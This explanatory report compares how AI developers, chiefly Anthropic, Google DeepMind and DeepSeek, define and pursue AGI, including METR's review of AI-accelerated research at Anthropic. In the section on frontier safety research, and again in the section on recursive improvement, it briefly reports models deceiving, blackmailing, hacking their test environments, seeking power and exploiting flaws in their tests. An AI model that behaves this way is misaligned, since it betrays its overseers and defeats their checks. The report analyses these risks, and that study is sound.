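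Critics of Amodei's timing think he extrapolates too confidently. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, using its own more precise version of the definition. If powerful AI were decades away, Anthropic would have much less reason to build the strongest models now. Amodei concedes that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. But progress in 2026 was faster than some sceptics expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% during the year, and that METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Faster progress weakens the case for planning around a distant date, though it doesn't show that Amodei's earliest date is right.

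A deeper objection is that calling powerful AI "inevitable" ignores that people can choose whether to build it. "We could stop the labs," thezvi wrote, and the companies could also choose to stop. Scaling laws predict how models improve if companies keep spending money on larger ones, but not whether companies will keep spending or governments will let them. Anthropic is also one of the few companies whose spending keeps the trend going.

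Anthropic replies that no company can change the outcome by dropping out. Its co-founder Jack Clark published a joint statement, backed by Amodei, warning that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories said that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that powerful AI is inevitable. If developers can slow down together, they partly control when powerful AI arrives. Amodei accepted this in September 2026, when he called on the whole industry to slow down.

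### The claim that safety research needs frontier models

Amodei argues that nobody can work out from first principles how advanced AI will behave. He compares training a model to growing something rather than building it, and lists unintended behaviours that researchers have observed in AI systems, including deception, blackmail and cheating on tasks by hacking the software environment.

Amodei's main example is the classic argument that AI will seek power. In this argument, a model learns to pursue many goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and eventually tries to take it from people. Amodei thinks this argument relies on an unstated assumption that a model consistently pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated. A model picks up many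 humanlike motivations from the text it trains on, and later training seems mostly to select among these "personas" instead of giving it a new goal.

He is still worried despite that finding. He suggests that a model could imitate science fiction about AI rebellions, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else. Models behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem that arises in training might not show up in tests. On this view, a safety researcher without access to the strongest models would be studying the wrong ones.

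This is a good argument for studying frontier models, but a weaker one for building them. METR does not train frontier models, yet its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, studying the company's unreleased models and internal data. Anthropic is inviting outside evaluators to work inside the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture. Developers decide what outsiders may see, so anyone who doesn't build models depends on their goodwill, though a law could require them to give outsiders access.

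How much Anthropic's models help safety also depends on how the company uses them. The same system can search for deceptive behaviour or make the next system stronger. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The result would have been some of the best evidence on whether the company builds frontier models mainly for the reason it gives.

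### The claim that a careful leader can make rivals compete on safety

A company with some of the best models has influence that a campaign group lacks. If it adopts a safety practice and still wins customers, its rivals can no longer say the practice is unaffordable, and their staff and regulators may ask why they have not adopted it. Amodei has called this a "race to the top".

The best evidence for this strategy is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to assess its models for catastrophic risks and strengthen its safeguards as the models become more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, credits Anthropic with publishing the first such policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within the next eight months. They might have done so anyway, since governments were also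 pressing for such policies, but Anthropic's example probably helped.

Rivals can also copy a leader that relaxes its standards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in February 2026, moved away from hard commitments. GovAI welcomed some additions, such as regular risk reports, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. According to EgoistAI's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had already loosened the policy in version 2.2, which narrowed the security requirements for its more dangerous models.

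An Anthropic employee defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. GovAI also thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also shows that the company's influence is limited, because a developer that will give up a safeguard when its rivals do not match it can't put much pressure on them to adopt it.

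Anthropic needs strong models for its example to matter, but each one may also push competitors to speed up. McCandlish made a similar point when explaining why the company keeps its research methods secret, saying that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Secrecy may stop rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, but they can still see how good its products are.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

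### A threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's formal rules address Amodei's worry about AI building its own successors. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The July 2026 version was the ninth, and the fifth since February. Anthropic says it wrote the original policy for risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. In 2023 language models were essentially chat interfaces, and by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take long sequences of actions.

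One of the policy's thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Version 3.1, from April 2026, sets it at "compressing two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year", as quoted by EgoistAI. A model could cross this threshold without helping anyone build a weapon. The concern is that dangerous abilities would arrive faster than safeguards, leaving the company less time to notice and fix problems.

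Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a substantial speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

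The public statement was accurate, since a speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, but it poorly conveyed how close the company was to its own threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

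### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR published that review on 5 November together with its main findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

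METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

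The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of successive Anthropic models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of the acceleration was hidden from outsiders because it depended on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express described three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. These internal models made it untenable to argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change in its rate. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

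The estimate, however, depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on a growing number of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure. A doubling on well-specified tasks does not necessarily mean a doubling in broader ability.

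METR attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80%, to AI, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in the first burst of acceleration in late 2025. AI mainly assisted human researchers and could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

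Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, those using the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had estimated with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if these estimates were right, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run and decide which ones are worth running. People also tend to misjudge how much a tool helps them. The gap between 12 and two is a good reason to rely on the test scores more than the polls.

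METR found no significant bottleneck in compute, data or new ideas that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. This is its most worrying finding, because it leaves open the possibility that AI will speed up its own development even further. It is also among the least certain, because METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more information.

The public can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but called the material commercially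 sensitive and said revealing it could make the risks worse. Both reasons may be true, though the safety reason also supports Anthropic's commercial interest. thezvi would like Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

### The threshold and the share prospectus

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The comparison is inexact because METR measured progress against a period starting in March 2024, while the April version of the policy used progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress was slower in the later period, a doubling on METR's measure would fall short of the policy's threshold.

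On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amended share prospectus filed with the US securities regulator. The threshold applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected, and Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. With this wording, Anthropic avoided agreeing with Cotra, who thought the speed-up had already happened, and so avoided conceding that it should have declared the threshold met earlier.

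US law lets investors sue over materially false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to make this disclosure accurate. Buyers would learn, while deciding what the company was worth, that it had reached a warning line in its own policy on catastrophic risk. KSL reported that the share sale could be the largest in history.

Public investors would also be buying into an unusual form of governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and would gain the power to choose a majority of its board. These arrangements allow directors to put safety ahead of profit but do not require it. Selling shares to the public would give Anthropic more money for compute, but also many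 more owners who would lose money if it slowed down.

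## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google, Meta and Microsoft already have public shareholders, which Anthropic was seeking in November 2026, and they had large businesses to protect when they adopted general AI as a goal. Google's researchers have worked out in unusual detail what would count as AGI and what might follow it. Meta, xAI and Microsoft say much less about that, and their wording differs mainly on whom the technology should serve and how freely it should act.

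### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's short definition of AGI leaves open which humans a system has to match. Some of its researchers, including Shane Legg, had already offered an answer. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by performance, or how well they do a task compared with people, and by generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

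| Level | Performance compared with people | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Emerging AGI |
| 2 | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3 | At least the 90th percentile | Expert AGI |
| 4 | At least the 99th percentile | Exceptional AGI |
| 5 | Better than everyone | Artificial superintelligence |

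Level 0 is for tools that use no AI, such as a calculator. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is at level 5 because it does this better than the world's top scientists. But it does nothing else, so it belongs in the narrow column, and improving it further would not move it closer to AGI.

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI might be superhuman at some of them. "Skilled adults" means adults who have the relevant skill. At writing English, for example, a system is compared with people who are literate and fluent in it.

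Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is the best match for many existing definitions, but they match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. Google could therefore announce AGI well before OpenAI, even if their systems were equally good. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be autonomous, while the Google DeepMind researchers put autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. On their view, a developer could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone. They also don't require a system to be deployed to count as AGI, which rules out definitions based on profits or economic growth.

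The grid has no list of tasks and no figure for how many a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent. Another weakness is that generality is all or nothing, so a model that does most office work but learns new skills badly fits neither column. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this approach in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and diversity of the tasks a system has mastered.

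In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind later proposed a way to test systems. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. A tester would give a system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks, then calculate the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty. A system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would probably fail at some things that most people can do.

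The comparison group in this proposal is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, an easier standard than the skilled adults used in the 2023 paper. The change is notable because Legg co-wrote both papers. If Google describes a system as human-level, the term could refer to either group.

### What Google DeepMind expects after AGI

Google DeepMind's June 2026 report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats AGI as a point on a longer scale. It uses AGI to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything, whereas level 5 of the 2023 grid requires only that a system outperform every individual. The report compares an ASI with an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten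 years on one problem using 2010 technology. The ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't win by building an ASI themselves.

The scale comes from the formal measure of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. For an agent π, it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, each with its own task. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes one more bit to describe therefore counts half as much. Nobody can calculate the score, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues use the score to argue that intelligence is a continuum that extends past the human level, so they do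 not need an exact threshold for AGI or ASI.

They then estimate how fast the inputs to AI are growing. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

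They estimate that even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a given AI task would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. They are most confident in this forecast because it only requires existing abilities to get cheaper. They acknowledge that the savings may be smaller in practice if the most useful work needs ever larger models.

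They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all happen at once:

- **More scale.** Developers keep increasing compute, data and the size of models. This is the only route with past data to extrapolate from, but high-quality text may run out later this decade.
- **New methods.** Researchers replace the current way of building models with something different. Nobody can forecast this well.
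- **Collectives.** Many AGI systems work together and achieve more than any one of them could, as people do in companies.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI keeps speeding up its own development.

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods will not reach AGI without additions such as continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. Once AGI exists, though, they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of copies, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. This argument is weaker than it seems, because they measure superintelligence against a well-coordinated group of specialists and say it is an open question whether near-identical copies gain as much from working together.

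Recursive improvement could be the fastest route, but experiments take time even if AI runs them, and factories still have to make the chips. A self-improving AI also needs tests to show which changes help, and it may run out of useful tests or learn to exploit their flaws. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, but further play eventually brought little improvement. The paper concludes that recursive improvement could accelerate explosively, fizzle out or do anything in between.

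The paper does not recommend any of the four routes or commit Google to building superintelligence. It calls for better forecasting and measurement, and suggests that society may face a series of transformations instead of a single one when AGI arrives. OpenAI, by contrast, has set a date for its automated researcher.

### Hassabis's change of role

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Some accounts in August 2026 wrongly gave the impression that Hassabis had left Google. In a message to staff that Google published, he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next (Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). He also kept his job running Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug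 discovery company.

He gave up daily control. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, left to start a research company in which Google is investing.

Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the reorganisation to delayed models and a series of departures. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, cited two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who told the news site Semafor that the move had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had forced him out. Both accounts could be true. The executive most identified with AGI at Google now advises on the models while someone else decides how to build them. In his message, Pichai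 asked staff to "accelerate" the work, so the change gives no sign that Google is lowering its ambitions.

### Meta: from general to personal

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and release it openly, if it could do so responsibly. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.1 models that July. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, he went further, writing that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to bring personal superintelligence to everyone.

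Zuckerberg described what superintelligence would do for its owner, such as helping them reach their goals, create things and be better friends, but he did not define it or give a test for it. He expected devices such as smart glasses, which pick up what the wearer sees and hears, to become people's main computers. This vision fits Meta's business, which depends more on people's social lives and attention than on office software.

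He contrasted this vision with that of unnamed others in the industry who, he said, want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". But an AI that far exceeds the best humans could do people's jobs as easily as it could help with their hobbies. Employers would presumably buy it too, and the letter does not explain how Meta would prevent that. The contrast with OpenAI has also faded, since Altman's 2026 principles likewise call for putting general AI in as many hands as possible.

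The letter weakened Meta's commitment to openness. Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits broadly, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might release less. Meta had by then set up a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It released the unit's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but kept the weights private.

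### xAI: understanding the universe

Elon Musk, who had co-chaired OpenAI when it began, launched xAI in July 2023. The company, which makes the Grok models, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Its stated goal at launch was to understand the true nature of the universe, and AGI would be a tool for doing so. Musk also presented this goal as a safety strategy, arguing that a very curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. That is a thin basis for safety, because an AI could be curious about people without caring about them.

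Musk gives dates for AGI more readily than most company leaders. In 2020 he said AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. A month later he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it in 2025, or at least within two years. At Davos in January 2026 he suggested it would arrive by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest.

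Musk's predictions for 2025 were wrong on any ordinary reading. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents working alone still failed at most research tasks that take a person a few hours. Musk was right that progress would be fast, and his forecasts for 2027 and 2029 are still open. But his date for AI more capable than any individual human has moved back as each deadline approached, so his forecasts are better evidence of his confidence than of when AGI will arrive.

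### Microsoft: superintelligence with limits

Microsoft was late to pursue AGI because its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from doing so on its own. The agreement also limited how large a model Microsoft could train, according to Fortune (2025). Once those restrictions ended, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, announced a superintelligence team on 6 November 2025.

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, described systems that work on particular problems within set limits and without a high degree of autonomy. He said Microsoft would not design them "to beat all humans at all tasks", and rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He argued that nobody knows how to contain or align a system that keeps improving itself, and that specialised systems make this problem less severe. In DeepMind's classification, he wants level 5 narrow AI but not level 5 general AI.

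Suleyman's leading example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sets for its readers, while doctors solved about 20% at best. He also promised everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and cope with daily life. That is harder to reconcile with specialisation, because a companion able to do all of that would be a general system, and its safety would have to come mostly from limits on its autonomy.

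Suleyman now puts more emphasis on control than he did in 2023, when he proposed a test that rewards independence, giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within months. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". In a September 2026 essay on a code of conduct for Microsoft's models, quoted in Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed*, he says Microsoft will "happily trade some autonomy for control".

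Suleyman admits that developers who accept fewer limits may advance faster, and that solving this would take coordination among companies and governments. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, so it can restrict its own systems and still offer general ones.

### The US developers compared

| Developer | Stated goal | Definition | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Automated AI researcher by March 2028, more compute, release in steps |
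| Anthropic | A safe transition through transformative AI | "Powerful AI": smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks, in millions of copies | Build frontier models, study their risks and press rivals to match its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AGI, with human health as the most important use | At least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, with five levels of performance | Gemini models and scientific AI |
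| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | None given | Personal assistants and devices such as glasses, with less open release than before |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | Musk's: smarter than the smartest human | Grok models |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Advanced AI that stays controllable and serves people | Specialised systems with limited autonomy, alongside OpenAI's models |

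## DeepSeek and other Chinese developers: AGI before profit

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave his fullest account of the company's aims to prospective investors in May 2026, whereas American developers have mostly set out theirs in charters, essays and letters to the public. DeepSeek was seeking outside funding for the first time, and Liang said it would put AGI research ahead of short-term revenue and keep releasing open models. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) put the planned round at 70 billion yuan, or about $10 billion.

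DeepSeek had pursued AGI since it was founded, although some coverage, such as The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*, gave the impression that Liang had just adopted this goal. The change in 2026 was that he accepted outside investment.

### An aim from 2023

On 14 April 2023 High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang co-founded, said it would set up an independent research body to "explore the essence of AGI" (Xu, 2023, *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*). Baptista of Reuters reported that the fund promised to serve "AI technology that benefits all of humanity", wording close to that of OpenAI's mission. High-Flyer's managing director, Lu Zhengzhe, denied rumours that the fund wanted AGI for trading and said that AGI was "much more useful and valuable". The fund named the new organisation DeepSeek in May.

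Liang gave an interview that month to the Chinese business publication Waves. "We're going to do AGI," he said (Yu 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, in translation). He thought large language models were probably a necessary step, and he was driven by curiosity about whether human thought is essentially a process of language. He had talked to venture capital firms, but they needed to sell their stakes eventually and wanted products quickly. That did not suit a company that put research first, so High-Flyer funded it instead.

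He repeated the aim in a second interview with Waves in July 2024. In *Deepseek*, a translation by the newsletter ChinaTalk, he says that "our destination is AGI" and that it might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He had no short-term plans to raise funds. He said money had never been the problem, but the American ban on shipments of advanced chips was. In early 2025, after its R1 model made it famous, DeepSeek was still turning away potential investors, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits*.

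### A leaked transcript

Liang spoke to investors online for about four hours in May 2026. In late July an unofficial document that purported to be a transcript spread across the Chinese internet. The copy on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial website, carries a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and it contains several garbled passages. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated part of the question-and-answer session, warns of possible errors and omissions. Bloomberg had not verified the document either, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

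There are good reasons to think that the transcript is broadly genuine, though its general argument deserves more trust than its exact wording. Fan and Li's sources said that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. In June, weeks before the leak, Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* cited a source who gave a similar account of the meeting, saying Liang had told investors that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else.

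### Continual learning first

Liang gives no formal definition of AGI in the transcript. He says that people define it differently and that this need not stop DeepSeek from aiming at it. His working standard is whether a model can learn a job as a new employee does. He argues that current AI already does better than people when a task comes with complete context and instructions, but that nobody can supply all the context of a real job. An experienced colleague asked to fetch Xiao Wang knows who Wang is, but an AI must be told who he is, what his job is, where to find him and what to watch out for when approaching him. A new employee picks up such knowledge in about two months, and Liang thinks a model that could do the same would be able to replace employees.

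Like the definition in OpenAI's charter, this standard is about doing people's jobs, and like Chollet's, it depends on the ability to learn. A model that scored very highly on every existing test could still fail it.

Liang describes progress towards AGI as a staircase on which each step uses the ones below it. The first step was the language model. Developers added chain-of-thought reasoning in 2025 and agents in 2026. The next step is continual learning, which means learning on the job as a new employee does. After that, a model could develop its own successor. Embodied intelligence, meaning robots that can do housework or care for old people, would come last.

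He put continual learning before robots so that the resulting models could do much of the later research. If DeepSeek started with robots, its researchers would have to do all the hard work themselves. He also excludes some popular topics, including video generation and world models (systems that learn to simulate an environment), because he thinks they do not raise the upper limit of intelligence at this stage. DeepSeek has kept the same goal for three years but changed its plan for reaching it. In 2024 he listed the ability to handle images and sound among the company's three main bets, along with mathematics and code, and natural language. He now treats it as a useful component.

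DeepSeek has begun to invest in the last step anyway. It bought a 141 million yuan stake in the robot maker Unitree in August 2026, according to *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (Kong, 2026), a profile in a Chinese business magazine. The stake may be a hedge in case robots arrive sooner than Liang expects, or a cheap way to learn about them.

Continual learning is the most important unsolved problem on the list. Liang told investors that nobody had found a method that really works, and that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not got any of them to work. He gave no date. He said the research is held back by a lack of ideas, so it needs few chips and no full-time staff, and he compared it to a "lucky dip" that anyone in the company can try. At the same meeting he said that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, a laborious part of training current models in which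 American companies had a head start. DeepSeek's most ambitious research thus depends largely on what its staff think of while they are busy catching up, which is a reasonable way to look for an idea but makes it hard to predict when DeepSeek will find one.

### No critical point

An investor asked Liang whether AGI would arrive gradually, without a critical point. He replied that "it has no critical point, but it is non-linear". Progress could speed up because AI can help with AI research. In his opening talk he had called the stage at which a model builds its own successor a singularity, a common term for sudden, runaway change, but he immediately took the word back and described a continuous process that might last a long time.

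The two halves of his answer are compatible, because a process can accelerate a great deal without changing character on any particular day. But a company that expects no critical point has no obvious moment to stop and reconsider. OpenAI's charter at least gave an example of when its promise to assist a rival would take effect.

Liang plans to reach AGI by making each model useful to DeepSeek first. The next model should help DeepSeek's staff develop the one after it faster, and if it does, other people will probably find it useful too. He called this "an odd narrative", though OpenAI and Anthropic also use their models to speed up their own research. He added that AI could not yet do this work without people.

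Continual learning is different from what people abroad call recursive improvement, although one investor suggested they were the same. A model could keep learning about the office where it works without making AI research any faster, and Anthropic's models sped up the company's research in 2026 even though Anthropic had not solved continual learning. Liang thinks continual learning leads to recursive improvement, because a model that learns continually could eventually take over the research.

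Liang also attaches fewer conditions to this stage than American developers do. OpenAI has distanced itself from full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has a formal threshold for AI-accelerated research. In the transcript, he describes a model that develops its own successor as just a step toward AGI. This may reflect how far away he thinks that stage is, and perhaps also how little public pressure he faces to discuss the risks.

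### Customers as a by-product

Liang gives little weight to consumer products. When many people started using DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025, he chose not to spend heavily on keeping them or making money from them. He compared such opportunities to sesame seeds that DeepSeek would pick up if they lay in its path, and AGI to a watermelon further on. The company once considered giving up its consumer products, but the users stayed even though it neglected them. Liang also regards revenue from businesses that pay to use DeepSeek's models through its servers as a by-product, and says the company has no sales staff.

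But he does not dismiss profit. He told investors that DeepSeek, unlike AT&T's research laboratory Bell Labs, "explicitly" has to make money. He expected business revenue of a few hundred million dollars in 2026. If technical progress stopped, he thought, selling access to existing models would be enough to support a listed company. Kong reports that annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, then doubled to $1 billion in about three months. In November DeepSeek began charging developers for web search tools.

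This growth makes DeepSeek less dependent on investors' patience, but it also makes Liang's priorities harder to keep. There is more money to make, and a company with $1 billion in annual revenue has customers who expect reliable service. Kong reports that DeepSeek had two major outages in 2026.

### Why the models stay open

Liang's commitment to open models is a little weaker in the transcript than in earlier statements. In 2024 he told Waves, "We will not change to closed source." In the transcript he says that DeepSeek will stay open and that its strongest models "may" be open too, because he sees no clear benefit in closing them. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relays a report by the state-owned outlet Yicai, also describes open release of the strongest models as likely.

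He defends openness partly on commercial grounds. He supposes that AI might eventually account for 10% of the world's economic output, and that no company could keep that much. He expects a company that aims for 5% to lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, until the share is too small to sustain a business. He calls this willingness to take less restraint, and thinks OpenAI will face one challenger after another because it hoped to dominate the market.

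Openness would still hurt DeepSeek if other companies could sell access to its models more cheaply. Liang thinks they can't, because running the models efficiently is difficult and DeepSeek keeps its prices modest. He concedes that others could use its models to undercut it if it tried to make much larger profits.

This is a better argument for low prices than for open models, because a company could charge little and still keep its weights private. Liang also argues that AI should be useful to everyone, and that publishing their work gives researchers a sense of achievement, which helps DeepSeek attract and keep them. These reasons are plausible, and DeepSeek has kept releasing its models. But the commercial argument depends on DeepSeek running its models more cheaply than anyone else, so DeepSeek would have less reason to release them if a competitor could run them for less.

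### The subject that never came up

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours of conversation covered by the leaked minutes. ChinaTalk suggests that Liang may worry less than others about the consequences of a race, and that a company that is behind has reason to hope the race is far from over.

One meeting with investors is limited evidence. The investors came to ask about returns, chips and competitors, and apparently none of them raised safety either. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, by contrast, discussed the dangers mostly in essays for the public. But ChinaTalk had already noted in 2024 that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity", not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. DeepSeek could do serious safety work without mentioning it to investors or in its mission statement,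 but neither the meeting nor the statement gives any reason to think that safety shapes its goal.

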